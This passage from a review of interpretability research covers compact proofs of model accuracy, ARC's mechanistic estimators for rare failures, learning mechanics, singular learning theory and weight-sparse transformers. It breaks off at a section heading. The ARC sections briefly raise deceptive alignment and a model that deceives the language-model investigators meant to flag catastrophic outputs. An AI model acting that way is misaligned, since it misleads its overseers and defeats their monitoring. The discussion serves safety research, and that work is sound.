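Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for a tiny transformer that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has one attention head and no MLP layers. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and the copies averaged 99.92 percent accuracy.

The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one raises its attention score by about 1.24, so it gets *e*^1.24, or about 3.4, times as much attention as the number just below it. Given 10, 20, 30 and 31, the head gives about 77 percent of its attention to 31, 23 percent to 30 and almost none to the others, and the model outputs 31.

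A proof here consists of a calculation on the weights and a mathematical argument that the result can never exceed the model's true accuracy. The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ (nearly 17 million) inputs. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the model works, but it would take far too long for a larger model or longer inputs.

Understanding the mechanism makes shorter proofs possible. Because of the way attention mixes its inputs, the model must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. This leaves far fewer sequences to check. Small numbers also get so little attention that a proof can treat all sufficiently small ones together and assume the worst case for them.

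| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row. The proven figure falls because a proof has to assume that every part it doesn't explain takes the worst possible values. Suppose the explained part of the model puts the right answer 5 points ahead of its nearest rival. If the proof shows that everything else changes this lead by at most 2 points, the answer counts as right. If it shows only that the change is at most 8 points, the answer has to count as wrong, even if the real change is tiny.

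This makes a proof less likely to mislead than the swaps and removals researchers usually use. A parasite feature can pass a swapping test, but a false explanation can only weaken the bound from a valid proof, not make it certify accuracy the model doesn't have. Gross and colleagues found some evidence that better explanations give better bounds. Several of their proofs relied on the approximation that attention depends only on the number receiving it. Models that fitted this approximation more closely tended to get higher bounds from proofs of the same length, although in the clearest case the fit accounted for only about 41 percent of the variation.

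A high bound alone doesn't show understanding, since trying every input gives the best possible bound, so the length of the proof has to count too. Gross and colleagues measured understanding directly by counting the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the model fully if the proof's assumptions about its structure were correct. That count is about a billion for trying every input and about 16,000 for the second proof in the table.

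### The problem of unstructured noise

The attention scores come from multiplying several weight matrices. Each matrix differs from the simple form that the explanation describes only by small errors that look like noise. These errors are still small in the product, but a proof that treats the matrices separately must assume that the errors combine in the most damaging way. In the experiments, this worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting bound on accuracy was worthless.

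For example, a hundred errors of size 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 1, because most of them cancel. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and add up to 10. This gap between the typical and worst cases recurs at every layer of a deep network.

Gross and colleagues could avoid the build-up of worst-case errors by multiplying the matrices out, but this makes the proof longer. They suspect there is often no short, readable reason why noise in a network doesn't build up. If so, a better explanation of the network's algorithm wouldn't help, because the errors cancel only as random numbers usually do. They suggest that researchers may have to give up worst-case guarantees and accept arguments about what typically happens.

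*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs, together with follow-up studies from 2024 and 2025, as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanisms, however researchers found it. A program uses the explanation and the weights to compute a guaranteed level of performance. A good explanation makes the guarantee tighter and quicker to compute. But grading more kinds of explanation doesn't by itself solve the noise problem. Gross and colleagues also learned nothing really new from the original proofs about how the models worked, and they didn't try them on a model with MLP layers.

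### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work on compact proofs and is now pursuing the alternative of typical-case arguments. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives a personal account of the plan:

1. Watch a model during training and detect structure as it forms in the weights.
2. Turn that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator, a procedure that estimates the model's average behaviour from its weights.
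3. Use the estimator to calculate how often the model would cause a catastrophe.
4. Train the model to make that estimate smaller.

According to *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 post that sets out the approach, an explanation might be as large as the network and just as hard for a human to follow. Nobody would have to read it, so the plan doesn't depend on how much a person can understand. People would still have to trust the estimator, so it matters which assumptions the estimator may make.

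ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is that an estimator must never rely on unobserved behaviour resembling observed behaviour. Winer applies this rule to every part of the model as well as to the whole. If two neurons are correlated on 100 sample inputs, the estimator may not treat them as correlated in general.

Suppose a network takes a string of 20 bits, and a rough analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0. Running the network on 100 different strings gives an output of 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator doesn't use behaviour on tested inputs as evidence about the rest, so it has to keep the estimate of 0 for the other million or so strings and return an average of 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. If the network does output 1 on every string, there should be a short reason for this in the weights,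 and the estimator must be given that reason before it can return 1.

### The Matching Sampling Principle

Such an estimator ignores most of what sampling reveals, so it might seem certain to do worse. ARC conjectures that it need not, and calls this the Matching Sampling Principle. In the version that *Competing with sampling* endorses, a network *M* with weights θ takes two inputs, a context *c* and a random input *x*. The conjecture is that every network architecture has a mechanistic estimator *G*, and every choice of weights has an explanation π that is not much longer than the weights, such that

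E_c[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_x[*M*(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x *M*(*c*, *x*)]

Here E is an average, Var is a variance, and ε sets how accurate the estimate should be. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples, and the estimator may take only about as long as running the network that many times. With ε = 0.01, it must be at least as accurate as averaging 10,000 samples, in roughly the same time. Without the context, the explanation could simply contain the answer for the estimator to copy.

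The argument for the principle starts from a network whose average output differs from what a rough analysis predicts. If the difference is too large to be chance, something in the network's structure must cause it, and an explanation could point to that cause. Whatever the explanation leaves out should be effectively random, so sampling has no special advantage there. This is an intuition, not a proof, and it suggests only that a good explanation exists, not that anyone can find it. A more practical version of the conjecture says that a second algorithm can build the explanation while the network trains, using an amount of compute comparable to that of training.

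An estimator would have to do better than sampling to find very rare failures. ARC expects that one that never does worse than sampling will do much better on networks with a lot of structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. Someone who knows this can measure each chance separately with about a million samples and multiply the results to get 10⁻¹⁸, but without knowing it they would need about 10¹⁸ samples.

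### Parts that cannot conspire

The calculation is valid only if the three conditions are independent. If the second and third almost always hold whenever the first does, the true chance is close to one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

Winer therefore wants to break a model into pieces that "can't conspire against you". He is concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims. Checking neurons one at a time couldn't rule this out, because deception would come from how they interact. This is a stronger form of Nanda's worry about combinations. Each piece has to be simple and independent of the others. In many of its algorithms, ARC tries to achieve this independence by writing an estimate as a combination of terms between which the estimator detects no correlation.

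A compact proof assumes that all the unexplained parts work together to produce the worst result, so its guarantees are secure but often weak. A mechanistic estimator assumes that they don't work together unless the explanation indicates otherwise. Its estimates can be much more precise, but they can be badly wrong if the explanation misses a connection. The Matching Sampling Principle doesn't rule out such errors, because it limits the error only on average over contexts. An estimator could satisfy the principle and still fail in one rare context, so satisfying it would not by itself justify Olah's "never".

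### An estimator for random networks

ARC has tested the idea on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) try to find the average output of one particular MLP over inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution.

A neuron's average output is easy to calculate in the first layer. Suppose a neuron receives two independent inputs, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and gives them weights of 3 and 4. Their weighted sum also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average of a ReLU applied to this sum is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating that average by sampling, with a standard error of 0.01, would take about 85,000 runs.

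Later layers are harder because the ReLU's output no longer follows a bell curve. The algorithm tracks the difference with cumulants, numbers that describe a distribution in increasing detail. First-order cumulants are the averages, second-order ones describe how the activations vary, separately and together, and those of third and higher order are zero for a bell curve. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants, up to some order *K*, from the previous layer's. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its input stays close to a bell curve and the higher cumulants matter less. Wu and colleagues show that the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*^*K*, where *n* is the number of neurons in each layer. With *K* = 3, doubling the width reduces the squared error about eightfold.

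For networks of a fixed depth, they prove that the best version can be faster than sampling by a factor of *n*. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, which exclude ReLU, so they also ran experiments on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling when *K* reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, which Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes to a lack of serious effort to optimise them for real hardware.

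The results on rare events are more relevant to safety. If an event has probability *p*, the typical error from *N* samples is about 1/√(*pN*) times *p*. When *p* is below 1/*N*, that error is larger than *p*, so guessing zero is more accurate than sampling. Wu and colleagues compared their method with drawing 5,695 samples, which took a similar amount of computation. For events 100 times rarer than 1 in 5,695, the method's error was under 30 percent. It beat the other methods they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

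ARC's method has a serious weakness with deep networks. ARC opened the problem to outsiders in a contest, whose first main phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. The best entries tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's unofficial summary, reports one entrant's measurements, in which the advantage of ARC's method with *K* = 3 over sampling fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32. For the second phase, the organisers switched to networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to give methods like ARC's a better chance.

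That may be a fair choice, since large language models are also much wider than they are deep. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on depth divided by width, which would make it smaller for such models. But the conjecture, like the proofs, covers networks with random weights.

### AlgZoo

Trained networks are much harder, even when tiny. In January 2026, *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), presented a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and give the position of the second largest.

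ARC requires an explanation of such a network to produce an estimate of the network's accuracy without sampling. One way to judge the estimate is to compare its error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation. A stricter way, surprise accounting, measures how much luck the explanation leaves unaccounted for, adding one bit for each fact about the weights that was as likely to be false as true. If the total is no larger than the number of bits that training needed to select the network, ARC considers the network fully understood.

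| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

For the smallest network in the table, ARC checked the signs and sizes of the weights, which took 14 bits, and made four comparisons between calculated values, which took another four. It also found two pairs of values that agreed to within one part in 2¹¹, which took 22 bits. The total of about 40 bits is plausibly what training needed. The explanation gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

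The 432-weight network shows how much an explanation can leave out and still look good. Several of its 16 neurons calculate the largest number seen so far with one position left out. This is a sensible way to find the second-largest number. For the list 3, 9, 7, leaving out each number in turn gives maximums of 9, 7 and 9, and the odd one out, 7, is the second largest. ARC used this idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99 percent of the time.

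ARC could not turn this into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy, although in many papers it would count as having found the circuit. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC could not untangle, and the small errors in its approximations add up, much as they do in compact proofs. ARC has challenged other researchers to match sampling on this network. It would consider doing so on most of the larger networks in the collection a major breakthrough.

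### From small networks to a real model

Three problems remain before this work could apply to a model that people use. The first is the structure that a network learns in training. The estimator for random networks starts from a bell curve and follows the simplest departures from it, but training can make particular complicated departures important. ARC hopes that advice, updated at every training step, could identify which ones to follow. It compares this to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and the update as the inductive step, and expects the inductive step to be much harder. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They think this may be because their method has good guarantees only for random weights.

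Another gap is the lack of a formula for realistic inputs. A bell curve has one, but the requests that people send to a chatbot are available only as examples. Even a perfect estimator needs a description of its inputs, and a sample of real prompts is unlikely to include those that occur once in ten million, so the estimate may miss the same rare cases that testing misses.

Finally, someone has to define bad behaviour. Gross and colleagues could prove a result about accuracy because the largest of four numbers has an exact definition. Winer lists a comparable definition of good behaviour among the things ARC's plan still lacks. It would have to be a precise mathematical function that scores a model's outputs or their effects on the world, though it could be far too slow to use in practice. *Competing with sampling* considers a substitute, a group of language models that investigates each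 output and decides whether it is catastrophic. But a model more capable than its investigators might learn to deceive them. The estimator could then correctly predict that the investigators would almost never raise an alarm, even if the model were dangerous.

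## Does understanding need a theory of how networks learn?

ARC's estimator for random weights was not designed to handle the structure that training creates in a network, and nobody can yet predict what that structure will be. Researchers usually look for mechanisms after training has finished, then start again with the next model.

The Mary-and-John circuit shows how GPT-2 small picks a name, but not why training produced that circuit when others would have worked, or whether different training text would have produced it too. Researchers also can't use a description of the finished network to choose between two explanations that pass the same tests. If a theory of learning showed that training almost never produces one of the two mechanisms, they would have an independent reason to prefer the other.

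*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, which 14 researchers published in April 2026, argues that such a theory is forming. The researchers hope it will do for interpretability what the theory of evolution does for biology. An anatomist can describe an organ without the theory of evolution, but needs it to explain why the animal has that organ.

### Learning mechanics

The paper calls the theory learning mechanics. In physics, mechanics explains how forces move objects through space. Training moves a network through the space of possible weights, and the gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each weight, acts as the force. The theory would start from the rules of training and make numerical predictions about a network's progress, internal representations, final weights and performance. It would mostly predict averages over many weights and inputs and does not aim for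 worst-case guarantees, so even a finished theory would not justify Olah's "never" by itself.

Part of the evidence comes from simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly. In the smallest case, a network multiplies its input by two weights, *a* and *b*, and training has to make their product equal to a target, *s*. If the weights start out equal and tiny, their product *u* follows

d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

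in suitable units of time. Growth is slow while *u* is near zero, then fast, then slow again as *u* approaches *s*. Starting from 0.001, a pattern of strength 3 is half learned at time 1.3 and a pattern of strength 1 at time 3.5. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that larger networks without non-linear functions can split into many independent patterns of this kind. Such a network learns in steps, strongest pattern first, although the training rule never changes.

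Other results treat networks as infinitely wide, much as physicists derive the gas law by assuming infinitely many molecules. This work revealed two ways of learning, which also occur in ordinary networks. In one experiment, a network with 200 neurons was trained to imitate another with three. Its weights clustered around the three directions that mattered when the researchers scaled its output down, but barely moved when they scaled the output up, although the loss fell in both cases. Someone looking for learned features would find very little in the second case.

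Regularities also appear in the training of realistic networks. When researchers train networks by gradient descent on all the data at once, the curvature of the loss in the steepest direction tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stay there (at about 200 for a learning rate of 0.01). On a loss curve shaped like a parabola with curvature *h*, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − η*h*, so if *h* is greater than 2/η, every step ends further from the minimum than it started. Theorists can explain fairly well why the rise stops, but not why it happens in realistic networks.

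The paper's remaining evidence is that some training settings can be worked out on a small model and reused on a wider one, and that different networks often end up alike. All this makes a theory of loss, curvature and training settings plausible, but none of it predicts a particular circuit in a language model. According to the paper, building up to such models will probably take considerable time.

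For interpretability, the most useful result would be a justification of assumptions that researchers now make largely because they are convenient. The paper names four:

- Features correspond to directions in activation space.
- Features and circuits sit in particular parts of a network.
- Each feature or circuit matters on only a small fraction of inputs.
- Complex computations are built from simpler, separable ones.

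A theory could show when each of these follows from the data and the training process, and when it fails. The toy model of superposition suggests what form such a result might take, because one can calculate how rare features must be before representing them in shared dimensions lowers the loss. No comparable result covers large language models. The paper lists even a formal definition of "feature" as an open problem.

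### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives a formula for which of several solutions will be most probable for a Bayesian learner. Such a learner assigns a probability to every possible set of weights and updates these probabilities as examples arrive. A region of similar solutions can have a high total probability because its solutions predict well or because it contains many of them.

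Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, set out the formula that combines the two. Without its smaller terms, it is

*F* = *nL* + λ log *n*

*F* is the region's free energy, which is minus the logarithm of its total probability, up to a constant shared by all regions. The learner therefore assigns the most probability to the region with the lowest *F*. *n* is the number of examples seen, *L* is the average loss per example at the best point in the region, and log is the natural logarithm. λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low.

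*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) illustrates λ with two weights, *u* and *v*, and a loss of (*u* + *v*)². Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the low-loss solutions form a strip. Cutting the allowed loss by a factor of 100 makes the strip ten times narrower, so its area shrinks by a factor of 100^½. The exponent, ½, is λ. If the loss were *u*² + *v*², both weights would have to be near zero, the area would shrink by a factor of 100, and λ would be 1.

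This exponent also explains the second term of the formula. After *n* examples, a set of weights stays competitive only if its loss is within about 1/*n* of the best. The volume of such weights is roughly proportional to (1/*n*)^λ, and the negative logarithm of (1/*n*)^λ is λ log *n*.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.010 and λ = 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.012 and λ = 2. A predicts better, but its weights must be set much more precisely.

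| Examples seen | *F* of A | *F* of B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 192 | 138 | B |
| 40,000 | 506 | 501 | B |
| 45,000 | 557 | 561 | A |
| 100,000 | 1,115 | 1,223 | A |

The odds switch from favouring B to favouring A at about 43,000 examples, because *n* grows faster than log *n* and the better predictions eventually outweigh the penalty for precision. The change is abrupt. The odds are about 120 to 1 in favour of B at 40,000 examples and about 70 to 1 in favour of A at 45,000, although neither solution has changed. The omitted terms can somewhat alter the number of examples at which the switch happens. If the initial odds had favoured B by a further factor of 100, it would happen about 2,500 examples later.

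The theory therefore predicts that learning can proceed in sudden steps, from simple solutions to more accurate and more complex ones, with the loss falling and λ rising at each step. *Patterning* (2026) points out that when solutions predict equally well, λ determines which algorithm the learner favours. Researchers would like this kind of help when two explanations of a network fit its behaviour equally well.

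### What the learning coefficient shows in language models

Nobody knows the true λ of a large language model, so researchers estimate it. They sample weights near the trained ones, favouring low loss and penalising distance, and measure how much higher the average loss is than at the trained weights. If it is only slightly higher, the weights can change in many directions with little effect on the loss, and λ is small.

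Hoogland and colleagues tracked this estimate while training a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. They divided training into five stages at the points where the estimate levelled off. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500, it had learned common phrases and begun to use word positions. The two parts of the induction circuit formed over the next two stages, first the heads that attend to the previous token and then the induction heads. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the fifth stage.

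Impressively, a single number calculated without any knowledge of induction heads separated these stages, and other training runs gave similar divisions. But the match doesn't show that changes in λ cause new mechanisms to form. The estimate of λ also fell during the third stage, whereas it rises in the standard example of a Bayesian transition. A fall in λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, so it is consistent with the formula, but Hoogland and colleagues say that a full explanation is still missing. The solvable network with two weights per pattern also learns in steps, which can be explained without Bayesian reasoning, so steps alone are weak evidence for this theory.

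In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compared the estimate of λ for larger models with how coarsely they could round the models' weights before the loss rose by 0.5. A model with a larger λ should need finer rounding. For Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, the relationship was nearly linear across a wide range of training checkpoints (*R*² = 0.98). Some correlation is expected because both quantities rise during training, but it need not be linear. Urdshals and colleagues caution that the estimates depend on the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

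Neither study tested the estimate against a known circuit in a large pretrained model. Ji and colleagues did so in November 2026 with Pythia-1B, on a task where the model has to choose the right closing bracket for a string of nested brackets. They first used ordinary interventions to find a circuit of 26 attention heads and MLP layers. Removing the directions in which the model keeps track of open brackets cut accuracy from 61.4 to 14.8 percent, while removing random directions had little effect. They then measured the loss around all 144 of the model's components at 154 points in training.

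They found that the usual sampling procedure moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions, so the procedure no longer measured the neighbourhood of the trained solution. When they kept the samples close enough to preserve the predictions, ordinary curvature accounted for almost the whole estimate. At one typical setting, the next correction added only 0.03 percent. This makes it less clear what singular learning theory adds to older measures of how sensitive the loss is to each weight.

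Ji and colleagues measured each component's importance by removing it, and found that curvature did change along with importance, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when they compared the change in each component's curvature with the typical change in importance across the whole model, so most of the agreement reflects a shared trend. Another measure, which counts how many directions are tightly constrained, was more specific to individual components. But it had a correlation of only 0.09 with the growing importance of components in the circuit, because they became more important along directions that were already constrained.

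At the end of training, ranking the components by their estimated LLC gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of removing them, with a correlation of 0.64. For brackets in natural text, where nobody had identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16. Researchers cannot yet use the LLC to locate a mechanism in ordinary text with any confidence.

### Gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner

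The formula compares all solutions at once, but gradient descent changes a single set of weights in small steps. A network that has reached B can't switch to A just because A has a lower free energy. There has to be a path from B to A that training is likely to follow.

Chen, Lau and colleagues studied this difference in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023). They found that the two kinds of transition need not correspond, and one that the Bayesian theory predicts never appeared in their training runs. They proposed a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that every transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart, but not the reverse. Most of the transitions they observed seemed to fit, though their analysis of two was inconclusive. If the hypothesis is right, researchers can use the theory to list changes that might happen in training,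 but not to tell which ones will.

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) partly defends the Bayesian theory. It models the late stage of training as a fluid spreading through a porous material, where some places are hard to reach. Hennick and De Baerdemacker conclude that, with reasonable training settings, the weights end up distributed roughly as the Bayesian theory predicts once it is modified to account for which solutions are accessible. This result concerns where training settles, but the mechanisms that interest researchers often form much earlier.

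The link was still unproven in 2026. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) says the theory has been verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its relation to transformer training is a conjecture. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) says there is growing experimental evidence that ordinary training also favours solutions with a low λ. Such evidence supports the general tendency the theory predicts, but not a specific forecast like the 43,000 examples above.

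### Predicting representations from the data

A theory could also start from the structure of the data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* cites 2024 work by Shai and colleagues that does this using belief states. A belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states of the process that produces the data.

Suppose a machine has two settings. In one it prints X 80 percent of the time, and in the other 20 percent. An observer who starts out undecided should be 80 percent sure of the first setting after one X, and 94 percent sure after two. With three settings, each belief consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle. If the machine also switches between settings according to known rules, the possible beliefs can form a fractal, which a researcher can calculate before training any network.

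Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on data from sources like this and used a linear map to find the predicted pattern in the residual stream. They knew from theory what to look for, which is rare in interpretability. But finding the pattern this way, as with a probe, doesn't show that the model uses it. They also had an exact description of the process that produced their data, and nobody has one for English.

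If the data largely determine what a network learns, different networks trained on similar data should resemble one another. The paper on learning mechanics collects evidence that they often do. Image generators with different architectures produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise. Networks trained on different image collections develop similar representations, and vision models and language models also resemble each other to some extent. Larger and better-performing networks tend to be more alike, and some studies found individual neurons that match across networks.

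The paper acknowledges that how similar two networks look depends on how researchers compare them. Two networks might give each picture the same nearest neighbours but arrange the large groups of pictures quite differently, so they would match closely on one measure and poorly on another. Similar representations also don't guarantee the same mechanism, just as identical behaviour didn't guarantee it in the recurrent networks that tracked odd and even counts.

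### Can mechanisms come first?

In 2023, well before the paper on learning mechanics, Olah argued for working without a prior theory. In his example, a probe finds a dog-head detector a layer too early, which shows how easily a plausible assumption can gain misleading support. The same caution applies to singular learning theory, whose estimates looked more informative before Ji and colleagues compared them with a circuit.

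Biology suggests that research at one level need not wait for research at another. Olah notes that people studied inherited traits before anyone knew that DNA carried them. Anatomists also made great progress without a theory of how bodies came to be. William Harvey described the circulation of the blood in 1628, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory of evolution.

Olah speculates that a theory of learning might come out of the study of mechanisms. He imagines that every valley in the loss landscape is "a shadow cast by some circuit", and that some circuits can form only after simpler ones. A map of these dependencies could then explain both the course of training and how loss falls as models grow. The two parts of the induction circuit appeared in an order that fits this idea, but that is one circuit in a very small model.

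Learning mechanics isn't meant to replace the study of circuits either. Its proponents compare it to physics and interpretability to biology, and accept that it would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. The comparison with biology is weakened by how quickly AI companies replace their models, often within months, whereas Harvey's account of the heart still holds because human anatomy has hardly changed. Researchers can explain a particular model without a theory of learning, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-2 small. But to predict reliably that the next model will work the same way, they would need either such a theory or enough comparisons between models.

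## Can models be trained to be easier to understand?

Training affects which mechanisms a network learns, so developers could change the training to produce simpler mechanisms instead of decoding whatever emerges. In the most detailed attempt, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models in which almost every weight is zero.

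In an ordinary "dense" model, a neuron can read from and write to every entry of the residual stream. If most of the neuron's weights are zero, it can read from and write to only a few entries. Spreading one concept over many neurons would use up scarce connections, so training should tend to keep each concept in a few neurons.

### Training and pruning

The models resemble GPT-2 and are trained on Python code. After each training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the others to zero. It starts with a dense model and gradually lowers the share of weights it keeps, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

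Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node in the model a switch. A node is a single neuron, one entry of an attention head's query, key or value, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one entry of the stream. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the pretraining data. They kept the weights fixed and trained only the switches, minimising the loss on the task plus a penalty for each node left on. The target loss was usually 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of 86 percent.

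### How the model closes a quotation

Python allows single or double quotation marks around a string, but the closing mark must match the opening one. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the circuit for this task in four steps:

1. The embedding of the opening mark writes to different entries of the stream for single and double marks.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these entries. One is positive for either kind of mark and serves as a detector. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
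3. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the detector as its key, so it attends mostly to the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from there.
4. A positive value raises the score of a closing double mark, and a negative value that of a single one.

As a made-up example, suppose the opening mark has a match score of 6 and the 19 other tokens each score 0. Attention shares are proportional to *e* raised to the score, so the opening mark gets about 96 percent of the attention. If the second neuron's value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head writes about 0.96 or −0.96, regardless of the text in the string.

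The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, whereas the Mary-and-John circuit has 26 entire attention heads. Removing the 12-node circuit from the intact model badly damages performance on the task. But its two neurons and its attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them, so the explanation doesn't cover everything these parts do.

Another circuit led to a prediction that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the result is high enough. Two open brackets among ten tokens average 0.2, but among 40 tokens only 0.05. If the threshold were 0.15, the model would treat the longer nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model does make this error on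 long lists. So do dense models of similar ability, which nobody had analyzed.

Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple, so these are favourable cases. They could only partly explain the third, which tracks the type of a variable.

### What sparsity costs

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. At a fixed model size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider without adding nonzero weights improves both, because training has more places to put the same number of connections.

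Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense one of comparable ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. On an Nvidia H100, the units that do this can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Sparse models mostly can't use the faster units because their nonzero weights are scattered. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that models with this kind of sparsity can never be as efficient as dense ones.

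They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as a challenge in November 2026. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) used models with about 416 million weights, trained to predict steps in formal proofs. Even the sparsest had about 42 million nonzero weights, a tenth of the total, so it was far less sparse than OpenAI's sparsest models.

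### Does the small circuit belong to the model?

The pruning procedure looks for any small set of nodes that does the task, which may not be the set the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested this on two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, so the main result mostly held up. But pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to predict "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95 percent accuracy, compared with about ten for choosing the right pronoun.

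A second experiment used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Every sentence used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by choosing the pronoun that matched the first name or by choosing the one that didn't match the second. The complete model was right 81 percent of the time when both names were the same sex, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that followed that rule and were almost always wrong on same-sex sentences.

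Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. He set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average values because this gave smaller circuits, but he later suspected that averages might have been more faithful. The results therefore don't refute OpenAI's circuits, and the bracket prediction held in an unpruned model. One commenter, who works on parameter decomposition, suggests checking pruned circuits with the kind of adversarial search his field uses.

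Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning by studying one weight at a time. They removed a weight, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short program describing when the weight matters. If removing the weight adds 0.0004 to the loss, and restoring it only where the description applies reduces that increase to 0.00004, the description recovers 90 percent of the effect. To pass, a description had to recover at least 75 percent and apply to no more than half of all tokens, and restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25 percent.

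| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. They also vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the descriptions, but the order of the four models stays the same. Most descriptions are simple rules about one or two tokens, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'", and they describe when a weight matters but not what it computes.

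This fits Gao's caveat that randomly chosen parts of the sparse models are much less clear than the selected circuits. Even in OpenAI's model, about 85 percent of the nonzero weights have no description that passes the stricter test. Some may have a clear role that such a short program can't express.

### Bridges to an ordinary model

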